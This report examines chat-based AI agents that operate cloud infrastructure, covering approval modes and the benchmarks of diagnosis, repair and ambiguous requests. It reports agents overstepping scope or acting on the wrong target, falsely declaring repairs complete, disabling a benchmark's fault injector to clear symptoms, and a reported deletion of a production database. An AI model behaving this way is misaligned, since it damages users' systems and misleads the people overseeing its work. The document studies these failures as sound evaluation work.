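# Chat-based AI agents for operating cloud infrastructure: oversight, reliability and error recovery

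## How a chat agent changes a running cloud system

A chat agent for cloud operations uses a large language model to carry out conversational requests by running commands and calling cloud services. Developers use these agents to deploy software. Operators use them to find and fix faults, a job that often falls to specialists in site reliability engineering (SRE), who keep running software available and repair it when it fails. The model itself only produces text. A separate program, the harness, runs the model's commands, returns the results to it and controls when to prompt the user.

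The large cloud providers now sell agents for this work. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, made its DevOps Agent generally available in March 2026, and Microsoft offers the Azure SRE Agent for its own cloud. An agent that can restart a service can also restart the wrong one, so it matters how often agents get such work right, whether people notice mistakes in time, and how much they can restore afterwards. An agent can do harm through an ordinary mistake, without trying to evade its supervisors.

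### The machinery underneath

Cloud customers manage the computers they rent remotely, by sending requests to the control plane, the shared services that create, change, route traffic to and delete cloud resources such as servers, databases and networks. A request may come from a web page, a program or a command typed in a terminal. The control plane checks whether the sender has permission and, if so, carries out the request, often within seconds. Changing one word in a command can greatly change its blast radius, the engineers' term for how much of a system, and how many users, a wrong action would affect.

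Many teams therefore make planned changes through infrastructure as code, in which files describe the cloud resources they want. A tool such as Terraform compares the files with what exists, prints the differences and then changes the resources to match the files. Colleagues can read a proposed edit before it takes effect, and earlier versions of the files stay available. However, reapplying an earlier version does not restore the system's earlier state. If someone deletes a database and then reapplies the old file, Terraform creates an empty database with the same name.

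Kubernetes, the widely used system that runs and restarts software containers across many machines, works on a similar principle. An operator declares that four copies of the checkout service should run, and Kubernetes starts new copies whenever the count drops. Each copy runs in a pod, and a named partition called a namespace separates one team's or environment's pods from another's. *KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) sorts Kubernetes operations into seven groups, including reading, modifying, deleting, scaling and running commands inside a container. Operations in the same group can differ greatly in risk. Deleting one finished job and deleting every pod in a namespace belong to the same group, and a command run inside a container may print a file or wipe a table. *KubeIntellect* also warns that a small syntax error or the wrong namespace can cause a chain of failures.

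Most companies run at least two copies of their systems, a production copy that serves real users and a staging copy for testing changes first. Staging usually holds less data and gets less traffic, so a change that works there can still fail in production. Providers have begun to narrow that gap for agents. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) describes a preview feature that lets an agent test a change on an isolated version of a production database, with sensitive data masked.

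An agent needs credentials to act on a cloud system, either a key or a short-lived token that identifies the caller to the control plane. The permissions attached to that identity limit what the caller can do. Some agents use the credentials of the person operating them and can do whatever that person can, while others have their own identity. Microsoft's *Run Modes* distinguishes permissions, which determine whether the agent can reach a resource, from the run mode, which determines whether it must ask before acting on that resource.

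### One request from start to finish

Suppose an online shop runs on Kubernetes, and an engineer types "checkout is slow, please fix it" into a chat window. The engineer does not know that a colleague deployed a new version of the checkout service half an hour earlier, or that this version opens connections to the payments database and fails to close them.

The harness passes the engineer's sentence to the model along with standing instructions from the product's maker, a list of available tools, and often notes on past incidents. The engineer does not see these additions.

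The model then writes commands that list the pods, fetch a graph of response times and print the last few hundred lines of the logs. Because these commands change nothing, a harness will commonly run them without asking for approval, as Microsoft's agent does. The chat says that the agent is checking metrics and logs, but it does not show the exact queries, any output that the harness cut for length, or anything that the agent did not look at. In this case, the agent finds that the checkout pods are using 94% of their memory, and it never opens the database's metrics.

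The agent uses this evidence to diagnose the fault causing the failure, and concludes that checkout is running out of memory. The engineer can read this conclusion and the evidence for it in the chat, but not the other explanations that the model rejected or never considered.

The agent next proposes a repair, a change to the running system that restores service. It writes `kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout -n shop-prod`, which replaces the pods a few at a time. It could have proposed more memory, more pods or a return to the morning's version, but the engineer sees only the option it picked and may not see the command itself. Microsoft's published sample prompt for its agent shows a description of the action, the application's name, a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and Approve and Deny buttons. The description is easier to read than the command, but a reader who relies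 on it has to trust that it matches the command.

The harness then either shows an approval prompt or runs the command immediately, depending on settings kept outside the chat. If there is no prompt, the engineer learns of the restart only when the agent reports it.

If the engineer approves, the control plane checks the credentials, accepts the command and replies that the deployment has restarted. The reply confirms that the command went through but doesn't show how fast checkout is. If the old pods held customers' shopping baskets in memory, the restart erases them, and the output doesn't show this.

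Finally, the agent reads the memory figure again, finds 42%, and reports that it restarted checkout and that memory is back to normal. Both statements are true, but the new pods leave connections open just as the old ones did, and by six o'clock checkout is slow again. The agent checked the symptom its diagnosis predicted but did not check the problem the engineer had reported. A real run may repeat this cycle of reading, proposing, running and reading again many times, and each line of the chat then summarizes more and more work.

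There is often a fuller record of a change than the agent's report in the chat. Microsoft says its Azure agent logs every change it makes in a separate monitoring service, including the exact operation, the condition that prompted it and the result. AWS keeps a journal of each reasoning step and action its agent takes, and the agent cannot alter the entries. These records help only if someone reads them, and the person in the chat has little reason to do so while the agent's report sounds right.

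### What conversation changes

An engineer who types a restart command chooses the object, the action and the environment, and knows what those choices are even if they are wrong. When the engineer instead tells a chat agent "please fix it", the model makes all three choices and the engineer only judges the model's proposal. The request also sets no limit on how far the fix should go. An overstep is an action on the wrong object, or one broader than the request needed, and a short request does little to prevent it.

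Scripts give up flexibility for predictability. Microsoft presents this as a weakness, because a script runs the same action whatever the circumstances, whereas the agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart one day and extra capacity the next, depending on the evidence. This flexibility helps when circumstances have changed, but it weakens the main reason for rehearsal, which is to know which commands will run in production. A team can learn this by running a script in staging, but watching an agent handle an incident there shows only which commands it chose that time.

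Infrastructure as code puts the most steps between deciding on a change and making it. An engineer writes the edit, a colleague reviews it, and the tool prints what it will do before anything changes. A direct repair from a chat window skips these steps and can leave the files not matching the system, so the next person to apply them unknowingly reverses the repair. But code review can also fail. When AWS announced a feature that checks code changes before release, it acknowledged that teams under pressure approve changes without examining them thoroughly. Such a review offers about as much protection as an approval button clicked out of habit.

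The advantage of conversation over all of these older methods is that the agent can ask what the user means. A question such as "Do you mean the shop's checkout or the one in the staging cluster?" takes a few seconds, and a script would not ask it. How much this helps depends on whether the agent recognises that it needs to ask.

### From ChatOps to agents that choose their commands

Engineers were running operations work from chat well before language models could be used for it. GitHub, the code-hosting company, built a chat bot named Hubot and released it as open source in 2011, and the use of such bots for operations became known as ChatOps. An engineer typed a set phrase into the team's channel, for instance to deploy a named application to production, and the bot ran the script that a colleague had written for that phrase. It ignored any other phrase. Everyone in the channel saw the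 request and its output, so newcomers learned by watching, and colleagues could see a mistaken deployment.

Language models first removed the need for set phrases. A bot could now match "put the new version live" to the right script, so people no longer had to memorise syntax, but the list of possible actions stayed the same. The larger change came when products let the model compose the action itself, to varying degrees. The AWS agent is still limited to a set of operations that AWS maintains, though the model chooses among them. The Azure agent can run nearly any command that Azure's command-line tool accepts. KubeIntellect differs most from Hubot. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini explain that when no existing tool fits a request, the system writes a new Python script, tests it in a sealed environment and adds it to its own toolset.

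The limits on these agents have changed quickly. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that its agent still needed a user's approval for any action it took on that user's behalf. According to AWS documentation from June 2026, the only changes its agent's tools could make were to open tickets and support cases. Two months later, the AWS agent could change live resources.

### The main types in late 2026

General coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, were made for writing software, but many developers run them in a terminal that is already signed in to a cloud provider. The control plane receives the developer's credentials whether the developer or the agent runs a command, so a command that works for one works for the other. Approval is a local setting. These agents commonly read files freely and ask before running riskier commands, until the user allows a whole class of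 commands in advance or turns the prompts off. A team can also choose a more cautious setup. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, works on its own cloud machine. *Cognition Launches Devin on AWS Transform*, a Cognition press release carried by Business News This Week, describes an integration with AWS in which Devin can write and test infrastructure as code without approval, but must submit it for review, and engineers decide when to merge and deploy it.

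The cloud providers' operations agents start with the running system. The Azure SRE Agent has two main settings. In Review mode, it investigates freely but asks before running any write command on Azure infrastructure, and only users with an administrator role for the agent can approve. In Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports. Microsoft blocks the agent in every mode from deleting resources or touching the service that stores passwords and keys. The agent begins with read-only access, so it cannot change anything until someone grants it more. This is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because Microsoft says that an agent that lacks a permission asks for temporary access to act on a user's behalf.

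A new agent starts in Review mode, but that setting is only a fallback, because each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own. Microsoft gives Autonomous as the default for both, but on the same page recommends Review for production incidents. A team that grants write access, sets up a response plan for production and accepts the defaults therefore gets an agent that repairs production without asking, against Microsoft's advice. Microsoft also suggests two to four weeks in Review mode, after which a team can switch the kinds of action it always approves to Autonomous. This advice deserves some caution, because a few weeks of steady approvals show that people kept approving the agent's actions, but are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a fault that occurs twice a year.

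Review mode requires approval only for Azure infrastructure commands. The agent decides for itself whether to send emails, post to Microsoft's Teams chat service or query outside data sources, unless an administrator adds separate rules for these actions.

AWS took longer to let its agent change resources. AWS designed the agent to start investigating as soon as an alert arrives and to produce a plan with steps to resolve the incident, confirm that the fix worked and revert it if necessary. At first, people carried out the plan. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the write feature that AWS added on 25 August 2026. An administrator has to turn the feature on and give the agent a role that limits what it can do. AWS's ready-made policy for the role permits almost everything outside identity and account management. An operator must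 still approve every write operation, and AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation. The agent cannot perform deletions, even with an operator's approval.

Takayama tried the agent twice from the chat. In the first trial, he removed a firewall rule, which cut an application off from its database. The agent investigated and planned to restore the rule, but couldn't do so because the operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second, a network route had broken. The agent asked for approval, Takayama clicked the button, and the route and the application came back. Two trials in a prepared demonstration can't establish how reliable the agent is, but the first shows that it could diagnose a fault and still be barred from a one-line repair. According to MarketBeat, AWS introduced a successor, the AWS Ops Agent, in December 2026.

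Approval can also depend on how a task began. The FinOps Agent, which AWS offers for managing cloud costs, creates tickets without an approval prompt when they are part of a scheduled automation, because the user authorised that step when setting up the automation. Its messages to the Slack chat service never need approval. Tickets and messages are mild actions, but this pattern matters more for stronger ones because a scheduled task may run months after a person authorised it, when that person is not looking at the system.

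The remaining type is open-source assistants for Kubernetes. K8sGPT runs a set of hand-written checks over a cluster and uses a language model to explain the problems they find. HolmesGPT lets the model choose which logs, metrics and cluster data to read next. Both mainly read data and don't change the cluster in ordinary use, so they rarely need approval. KubeIntellect, a research system, can perform a much wider range of operations, including deletion. It rejects privileged requests from users who have read-only access. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini also designed it to ask for clarification or approval when the language model detects ambiguity or uncertainty. A KubeIntellect user may therefore not be asked about a doubtful action if the model fails to detect the problem, whereas Microsoft's harness for Azure stops at a write command in Review mode regardless of the model's confidence.

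### Where a mistake can still be dealt with

It is best to deal with a mistake before the agent acts. Permissions can prevent access to the wrong object, a harness can block a class of commands, a trial in staging can expose a bad idea, and an approval prompt gives a person the chance to refuse. In the checkout example, the prompt came too late to do much good because the agent had already misdiagnosed the problem, and the restart it proposed was sensible given that diagnosis. To catch the error, the engineer would have had to ask what the agent had not examined.

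There is a second chance to catch a mistake soon after the action, while the damage is small and the cause is recent. The agent's own check, an alarm, or a colleague who looks at the response times instead of the report may reveal the problem. Some tools allow more time for this by releasing changes gradually, so that a bad version reaches a few users before it reaches all of them. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026) describes a demonstration at the same AWS event in which a developer used a coding agent to build an application and then set it to reach users gradually, with an option to roll it back.

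After that, operators can only try to recover. Sometimes they can use a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier recorded state, such as the version of checkout that the shop ran that morning. If no such state exists, they need a compensating action, which offsets the effect of the original one, such as writing to the customers whose baskets vanished. AWS and Microsoft don't let their agents delete things, which prevents one large class of unrecoverable mistakes, but others remain. A restart destroys whatever a program held only in memory, and a message to customers can't be unsent. In Azure's Review mode, the agent prompts before a restart but not before sending an email.

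## Benchmarks of diagnosis and repair on test systems

Most figures for how often agents succeed at operations work come from benchmarks, which give every agent the same prepared tasks under the same conditions. To test agents on this work, researchers deploy an application on a Kubernetes cluster that has no real customers, damage it in a known way, give an agent access, and check the system when the agent has finished. Because they planted the fault, they know what caused the failure, which engineers sometimes never find out in production.

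### How researchers build a test

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems of this kind. Each starts with a working application, such as a hotel-booking site or a social network made of many small services, and a program that sends it a steady stream of simulated user requests. A second program, the fault injector, then introduces a fault. For example, it may change a port number so that one service can no longer reach another, remove a setting that a service needs, or make a disk return errors. Some problems combine several faults.

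The agent receives tools for reading metrics, logs and traces (a trace records one request's path through the services). It can also run `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line program, which can both read and change the cluster. The agent has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis in plain language, try to repair the system, and submit a second message saying that it is done. It gets no feedback on whether the diagnosis was right.

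Every benchmark also needs a checker to decide whether a run succeeded. Clark and colleagues check diagnoses with a language model that compares the agent's text with the true cause and answers nine yes-or-no questions about the component, mechanism and extent of the failure. A diagnosis needs seven yeses to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdict matched a human expert's 95 times. They check repairs with ordinary programs that inspect the cluster and measure how many user requests succeed.

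Agents are harder to compare on a live cluster because the same fault can have worse effects in one run than in the next. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by injecting each fault once, recording what the diagnostic tools return, and replaying those results whenever an agent calls the tools, so every agent faces the same incident. Because agents can't change a recording, the benchmark's 754 cases measure diagnosis but not repair.

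### What counts as a repair

The first live benchmarks had weak criteria for a successful repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of two from 2025. AIOpsLab passed a repair if every service was up afterwards, and ITBench passed it if the alert had cleared. The restart in the checkout example would probably have passed both, even though the new pods went on leaking database connections. According to Clark and colleagues, a script that only restarts pods can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. They also object that both benchmarks ran the fault injector in pods that an agent could find and switch off. Doing so ends the symptoms but does not help an operator in production, where there is no injector.

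Clark and colleagues hide the fault injector and require both that the planted fault is gone and that the system is healthy again. The benchmark that Fu and colleagues published in September 2026 is even stricter. Its 20 tasks run on three applications, with 13 on a large imitation of the Slack chat service, six on a business-management system and one on an online shop. The agent has an hour and works from a single pod, with read-only access to metrics and logs and narrow permissions to make changes.

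Grading begins when the agent says it is finished or runs out of time. The outcome check keeps traffic flowing for three minutes and measures how much of it the service handles properly, how long requests take and how many fail. The limits for these metrics come from measuring the same application when it is healthy.

The safety check tests whether the repair will last and whether the agent did any harm while making it. It restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger, then confirms that the corrected setting is still in place. It fails any run in which the agent changed something outside the task's permitted scope, damaged protected data or removed a safeguard. An agent therefore can't pass by flushing a clogged queue, for example. A run has to pass both checks. Fu and colleagues ran a scripted reference fix to confirm that each task was solvable, and it passed all 20. They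 also ran an agent that did nothing, to confirm that the faults would not clear up unaided, and it failed all 20.

Of 3,000 trials, 2,129 passed the outcome check, but 990 of those failed the safety check. Adding the safety check therefore lowered the overall pass rate from 71% to 38%. *Incident-Arena* gives two different counts of failures (1,948 in the text and 1,861 in the tally of verdicts), but the difference is too small to explain the 33-point drop.

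Fu and colleagues single out one other benchmark with similar checks, InfraBench, which has 12 tasks in deploying, recovering and migrating infrastructure. It also tests again under sustained load and after a restart, but it uses a language model to flag risky commands and gives the agent full administrator access to the machines.

A strict checker can also be too strict. In 448 failures, the agent had changed a setting that the task didn't permit. Fu and colleagues could identify the setting in 439 of these. In 57 cases it was the right one, pushed past its allowed limit. The checks are hidden from the agents, so some of them may have broken a rule that nobody had told them about, and a human reviewer might have let a few of those runs pass. It is harder to excuse the 261 cases in which the agent changed a different part of the system from the one with the fault, which are oversteps by any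 reasonable reading. (UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of deliberately incomplete instructions, measures oversteps more directly.)

### How often agents pass

Clark and colleagues tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex alongside Stratus, a research agent for operations work that can undo a failed repair and try again. They ran Stratus with two models, for a total of four combinations of agent and model, and each combination attempted every problem three times. The combinations diagnosed the problem correctly in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs and repaired it in 40.4% to 78.5%. The best combination, Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, did both in 60.7% of its runs.

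These averages depend heavily on the kind of fault. Clark and colleagues took 34 of their problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench and modelled another 43 on similar failures. The remaining 13 involve less familiar failures, such as failing hardware and faults that reinforce each other. Claude Code got both diagnosis and repair right in 60.8% of runs on the 34 existing problems and 28.2% on the 13 unfamiliar ones. The corresponding rates were 57.8% and 15.4% for Codex, and 63.7% and 17.9% for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6.

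In one of the hard problems, a database crashed because its disk was returning read errors. The agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed the standard commands for examining a disk.

Another group of problems reproduces metastable failures, in which a brief disturbance causes an overload that then sustains itself. In one problem, services waited only 50 milliseconds for an answer before retrying, up to 30 times. A short burst of processor load made every request time out, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the burst had passed. Agents reliably found the application setting behind such failures, but none connected it with the capacity shortage that had made the system vulnerable. Some still repaired the system by correcting the setting and restarting the services.

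Clark and colleagues also ran every problem with background noise, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself, or other short, harmless disturbances. Diagnosis got worse for every combination of agent and model. For example, Claude Code's diagnosis rate fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they had been sent to fix. In several runs, they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating.

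Clark and colleagues conclude that repair withstands noise better than diagnosis. That holds for three of the four combinations, but the repair rate of Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. Some of the smaller comparisons are also unreliable. On the 13 unfamiliar problems, Claude Code succeeded in 19 of 39 runs with noise and 11 of 39 without it. Noise is unlikely to help an agent, so the difference is a fair indication of how much chance can affect results in a group that small.

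The models in those tests are no longer the strongest. Fu and colleagues tested ten newer ones, giving each model three attempts at every task at each reasoning setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. They report the best pass rate as 64.3% in one place and 65% in another. They attribute the 65% to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest setting, but their task-by-task results for that setting come to 60%. Across all settings, Astra passed 59% of its trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. The weakest model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, passed 26%.

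Twenty tasks are too few to rank the leading models. Astra's 95% interval runs from 43% to 74% and contains most of Opus 5.5's. The two models also fail on different tasks. When new records and background jobs fail together, Astra passed every time and Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 passed 87% of the time on a task in which sending messages becomes very slow, which Astra never passed. A few more tasks of either kind could change which model comes first. Half of the eight authors work at two companies, Abundant AI and Adrenaline AI, and the rest at two universities and a hospital, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the tests.

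Operators also need an agent to succeed repeatedly on the same kind of fault. Fu and colleagues used each task's pass rate to calculate how likely a model was to pass that task several times in a row. Astra averaged 41% for three passes in a row and 33% for five. The probability dropped much faster for agents with lower pass rates. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28% of single attempts but averaged 4.5% for five passes in a row.

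For the eight models with five reasoning settings, more reasoning raised the pass rate only slightly, from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of an attempt rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The interval for the gain runs from −4.8 to 13.8 points, so the results are consistent with either no benefit or a useful one. The pass rate rose by 9.7 points on tasks with several faults but dropped slightly on single-fault tasks.

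### Declaring success too early

Fu and colleagues logged what the agents changed and when, to see how far failing runs had got. Half of the agents took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with usable records, the agent carried out every action in the reference fix, but only 59% of those 1,638 runs passed.

The other 672 failed despite doing everything the reference fix required. About half, 340, failed only the outcome check. In some, the agent declared the work finished while a restart was still under way or a queue was still emptying. More often, the fault had left duplicated records, a backlog of messages or other damage that the agent didn't clear, so the service stayed outside its limits. The scripted reference fix avoided this problem. One likely reason is that it acted promptly, whereas damage builds up while an agent investigates.

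Another 329 failed a safety check, most often because the agent had made something worse. In 145 cases, it moved a maintenance window to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it corrected the limit on a service's database connections, then raised it past the permitted maximum.

Twelve of the tasks contain more than one fault. In 595 runs of these tasks, the agent carried out only part of the reference fix. Fifteen of those runs passed, but the agents declared 549 of them (92%) complete. They declared completion in about 89% of all 3,000 trials, so a declaration was almost no guide to whether the repair was complete. However, declaring completion was the only way to end a run before the one-hour limit, and it gave the agents no way to express doubt.

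In a separate test, Fu and colleagues altered one task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, which meant that no repair could hold. They required the agent to state whether the fault was resolved. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent wrongly reported that it was, each time after a test write to the database happened to succeed just before the fault returned. In the other six runs, it correctly reported the fault as unresolved. On the unaltered task, the same agent made the repair and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. The agent did check its work, but in the 11 failed runs it treated one successful write as proof of repair. A real intermittent fault could mislead it in the same way.

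Agents that declared success sooner after completing the fix passed more often. Among runs with the whole fix in place, agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. Agents that made no further changes passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. Fu and colleagues recommend that agents verify the repair under load and then make no further changes.

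That is sensible advice, though these figures don't prove it. An agent stops when it sees a healthy system and keeps working when it sees trouble, so a long delay may be a symptom of a run that was already going badly. Comparing runs of the same task partly addresses this objection, and the runs where the agent declared quickly still did better on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, by 20 points on average. But runs of the same task can differ in how much damage had built up before the agent acted, which would affect both the delay and the result.

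### Naming the cause and fixing it

Agents are more likely to repair a fault when they diagnose it correctly. Clark and colleagues found that repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs with a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent, its model and the noise, and in 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong one.

The second range is surprisingly high, and Clark and colleagues give two reasons for it. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to an action that often works, without understanding the fault. Others noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Without background noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Extra attempts are harmless on a test cluster, but in production each one is another change to a live system by an agent that has misdiagnosed the fault. Between 29% and 40% of the changes made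 by Claude Code and Codex used the Kubernetes command that restarts a deployment, the same step that could lose customers' baskets in the checkout example.

Other researchers have found a wider gap between diagnosis and repair. Fu and colleagues cite R2Act, which tests whether models can get from the diagnosis of a failure to a recovery action. Between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid action. They also cite DBA-Bench, a set of 106 tasks on a live PostgreSQL database. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Since trained people could solve nearly all of these tasks with the information available, impossible tasks can't explain the low automated score.

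An agent may also reach a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence. For each case in Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues mapped the facts needed to confirm the cause, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion, and compared that map with what the agent had looked up. In one case, a Kubernetes Service, which passes requests on to pods with matching labels, had no pods to send them to because its settings specified a label that the pods lacked. An agent that read the Service's settings but never looked at the pods' labels could still name the right cause without confirming the mismatch.

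OpenAI's GPT-5, one of eleven models tested, identified the right component and the right type of fault in 68% of cases on each of two test applications. In 33.1% of all cases on one application and 29.4% on the other, it did so without collecting all the required evidence, so nearly half of its correct answers were not fully confirmed. GPT-5 collected complete evidence but still gave the wrong answer in fewer than 4% of cases, compared with 21.7% and 18.1% for Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model.

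GPT-5 was reliable only on simpler faults. On the larger application, it diagnosed 88% of the easy cases and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard cases, in which a slowdown spread through many services that otherwise looked healthy. Experienced engineers also stop looking once the answer is obvious, and for simple faults they are often right to, but a person reading the chat can't tell whether the fault is simple and has to judge the diagnosis by the evidence the agent presents. If the agent habitually stops halfway, that evidence looks much the same for good and bad diagnoses.

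In ORCA-bench, another test of diagnosis that Fu and colleagues cite, the weakest model invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports. On ITBench-AA, in which models identify faults from recorded evidence, even frontier models scored below 50%. Neither benchmark includes repair, so these results show limits only in diagnosis.

### When faults overlap

All the live tests described so far give the agent one incident at a time and tell it that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead injected about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, at a steadily increasing rate. On average about six faults were active at once, with up to eleven at the peak. The agent was not told when a fault occurred. Every two minutes it received the full history of alerts and then had 110 seconds to investigate and act. Many of the faults were introduced as plausible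 changes to code or settings, which is how many real incidents begin, and the agent could repair those by reverting the change. The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes.

For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for linking the fault to its alerts, a third for naming the exact service and the file or setting responsible, and a third for a lasting repair. It can't earn a later third without the earlier ones. The final score is the average over all faults on a scale of 0 to 100. A single attempt at a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets, halves the final score.

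Keep-agent scored highest of the ten methods, with 41.3, nearly all of it from linking alerts and naming causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Keep-agent uses fixed rules to group the alerts and calls a language model once per turn to diagnose the problems and plan repairs. A script with no language model came second, with 33.5. It looks up each type of alert in a table and carries out the listed action. Claude Code and Codex, which make their own decisions throughout, never scored above 20.4.

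The few repairs that succeeded took a median of about seven to thirteen minutes, depending on the method, and by then the benchmark had often removed the fault itself. The 2.4% figure therefore does not measure the share of faults that agents can repair. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried two configuration changes that did not help and a patch that the benchmark's safeguards rejected. It reached the right answer, a rollback, two minutes before the fault disappeared, which was too late for the repair to count.

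In shorter runs, where faults stayed until the end, a simple agent repaired 50% of them when there were five and 18% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full test. Tian and colleagues note that the short runs differed in several other ways, so load is only one possible explanation for the difference. They chose two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to keep costs realistic for a team that handles many alerts a day. Stronger models might do considerably better.

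Lack of time was only part of the problem. With most methods, more than half of the actions targeted a service with an active fault but applied a remedy that didn't work. When the simple agent used Kimi K2.5, 44 of its 46 actions targeted faults that were never repaired.

Tian and colleagues also measured how this affected users by comparing each run with one in which nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine methods left more requests failing or slow than no intervention did, and the worst left 50% more. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one method did worse than no intervention, by less than 1%. Small differences mean little because the team recorded only one run without intervention for each application, but a 50% increase is hard to attribute to chance.

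### What a test system leaves out

In all these live tests, the agent works alone. No engineer approves or refuses its commands, answers its questions, or tells it that a colleague has just deployed a new version. The scores therefore don't measure how well an agent and a person would work together, as in Azure's Review mode. A person might stop a bad repair, but might also believe the agent when it reports that a half-finished repair is complete.

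The agent can also nearly always assume that something is broken. In production, many alerts are false alarms or clear up by themselves, and the right response is to change nothing. According to Fu and colleagues, ORCA-bench is the only benchmark they compared that properly grades such cases, which make up 195 of its 1,079 tasks. On the others, an agent loses no points for always finding something to fix.

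These pass rates don't predict how often an agent would succeed at a particular company. Fu and colleagues designed their tasks to probe weaknesses in the strongest models. Tian and colleagues based their mix of faults on one provider's severe incidents from 2020 and 2021, and deliberately made faults more frequent than in a normal hour. Commercial suppliers are using these tests anyway. Clark and colleagues note that SREGym featured in the launches of Devin Oncall and of a model from the monitoring company Datadog. To interpret such a score, a buyer needs to know which faults it covers and what the checker accepted as a repair.

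The test applications are also simpler than most real ones. None has years of undocumented settings or other engineers changing it at the same time. Several are public demonstration projects, whose code the models may have seen in training. Incident-Arena agents also had narrow permissions, which gave them fewer ways to do damage than Microsoft's agent has once a team grants it write access.

A pass rate counts all failures equally, so an agent that gives up without changing anything scores zero, the same as one that restores the service but corrupts customer records. The user measurements in SRE-Marathon partly separate these cases, but a team deciding how much an agent may do without asking would want to know how often each happens and how much of the damage is reversible.

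## Experiments with unclear instructions

The benchmarks of diagnosis and repair give every agent the same description of an incident, so they don't measure how much the wording of a request affects what the agent does. In ordinary work, an engineer who types "restart the stuck service" may have one service in mind while the agent can see three that look stuck. UnderSpecBench, a benchmark from July 2026, tests what agents do with such requests in operations work, where a wrong guess could delete a code branch or, as reportedly happened at the company PocketOS, a production database.

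### One task, 32 wordings

UnderSpecBench has 69 task families, which draw on documented incidents, published security flaws and the known behaviour of common tools. For each family, the researchers fixed the environment and a single correct action, then wrote the request in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. Any difference in results between two wordings of the same task therefore comes from the wording or from chance.

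The wordings vary in clarity of intent, certainty of target and blast radius. Clarity of intent is how plainly the request describes the action, and certainty of target is how well it identifies the object. Each has four levels. Blast radius has two levels, one for narrow operations and one for operations that are broad or hard to reverse. Each of the 32 combinations appears once.

This invented task is in the same style. A shop's cluster contains two copies of the checkout deployment, one in staging and one in production, and both have crashing pods. The correct action is to restart the staging copy. A clear request would be "Restart the checkout deployment in the shop-staging namespace." An unclear one would be "Checkout is stuck again, can you sort it out?" The cluster is identical in both cases, but the agent can't tell from the second request which copy the engineer means or that the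 engineer wants a restart.

After each run, ordinary programs check what the agent changed and record whether it carried out the intended action (I), whether it acted on a wrong target (W) and whether it went beyond the permitted scope (O). A safe success is a run with I but neither W nor O, and an overstep is any run with W, O or both. In the example, restarting only the staging copy of checkout is a safe success, restarting the production copy instead is acting on a wrong target, and restarting everything in the staging namespace goes beyond the permitted scope. Restarting both copies of checkout does what the engineer wanted but is still an overstep.

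Wrong targets and overly broad actions overlapped heavily. In each of the five setups tested, at least 84% of the runs with a wrong target also counted as too broad, so the two rates are not independent evidence.

The researchers tested five combinations of harness and model. They ran OpenCode, a coding agent that works with models from different companies, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. They also ran Haiku in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex. All the agents ran in fully autonomous mode, with no approval prompts.

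### How often the agents overstepped

The benchmark's headline result is that the agent violated at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Across all runs, including those in which it asked a question or stopped, requests led to a violation 27.0% to 46.3% of the time.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstep | Overstep, as share of runs with action | Asked a question |
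|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

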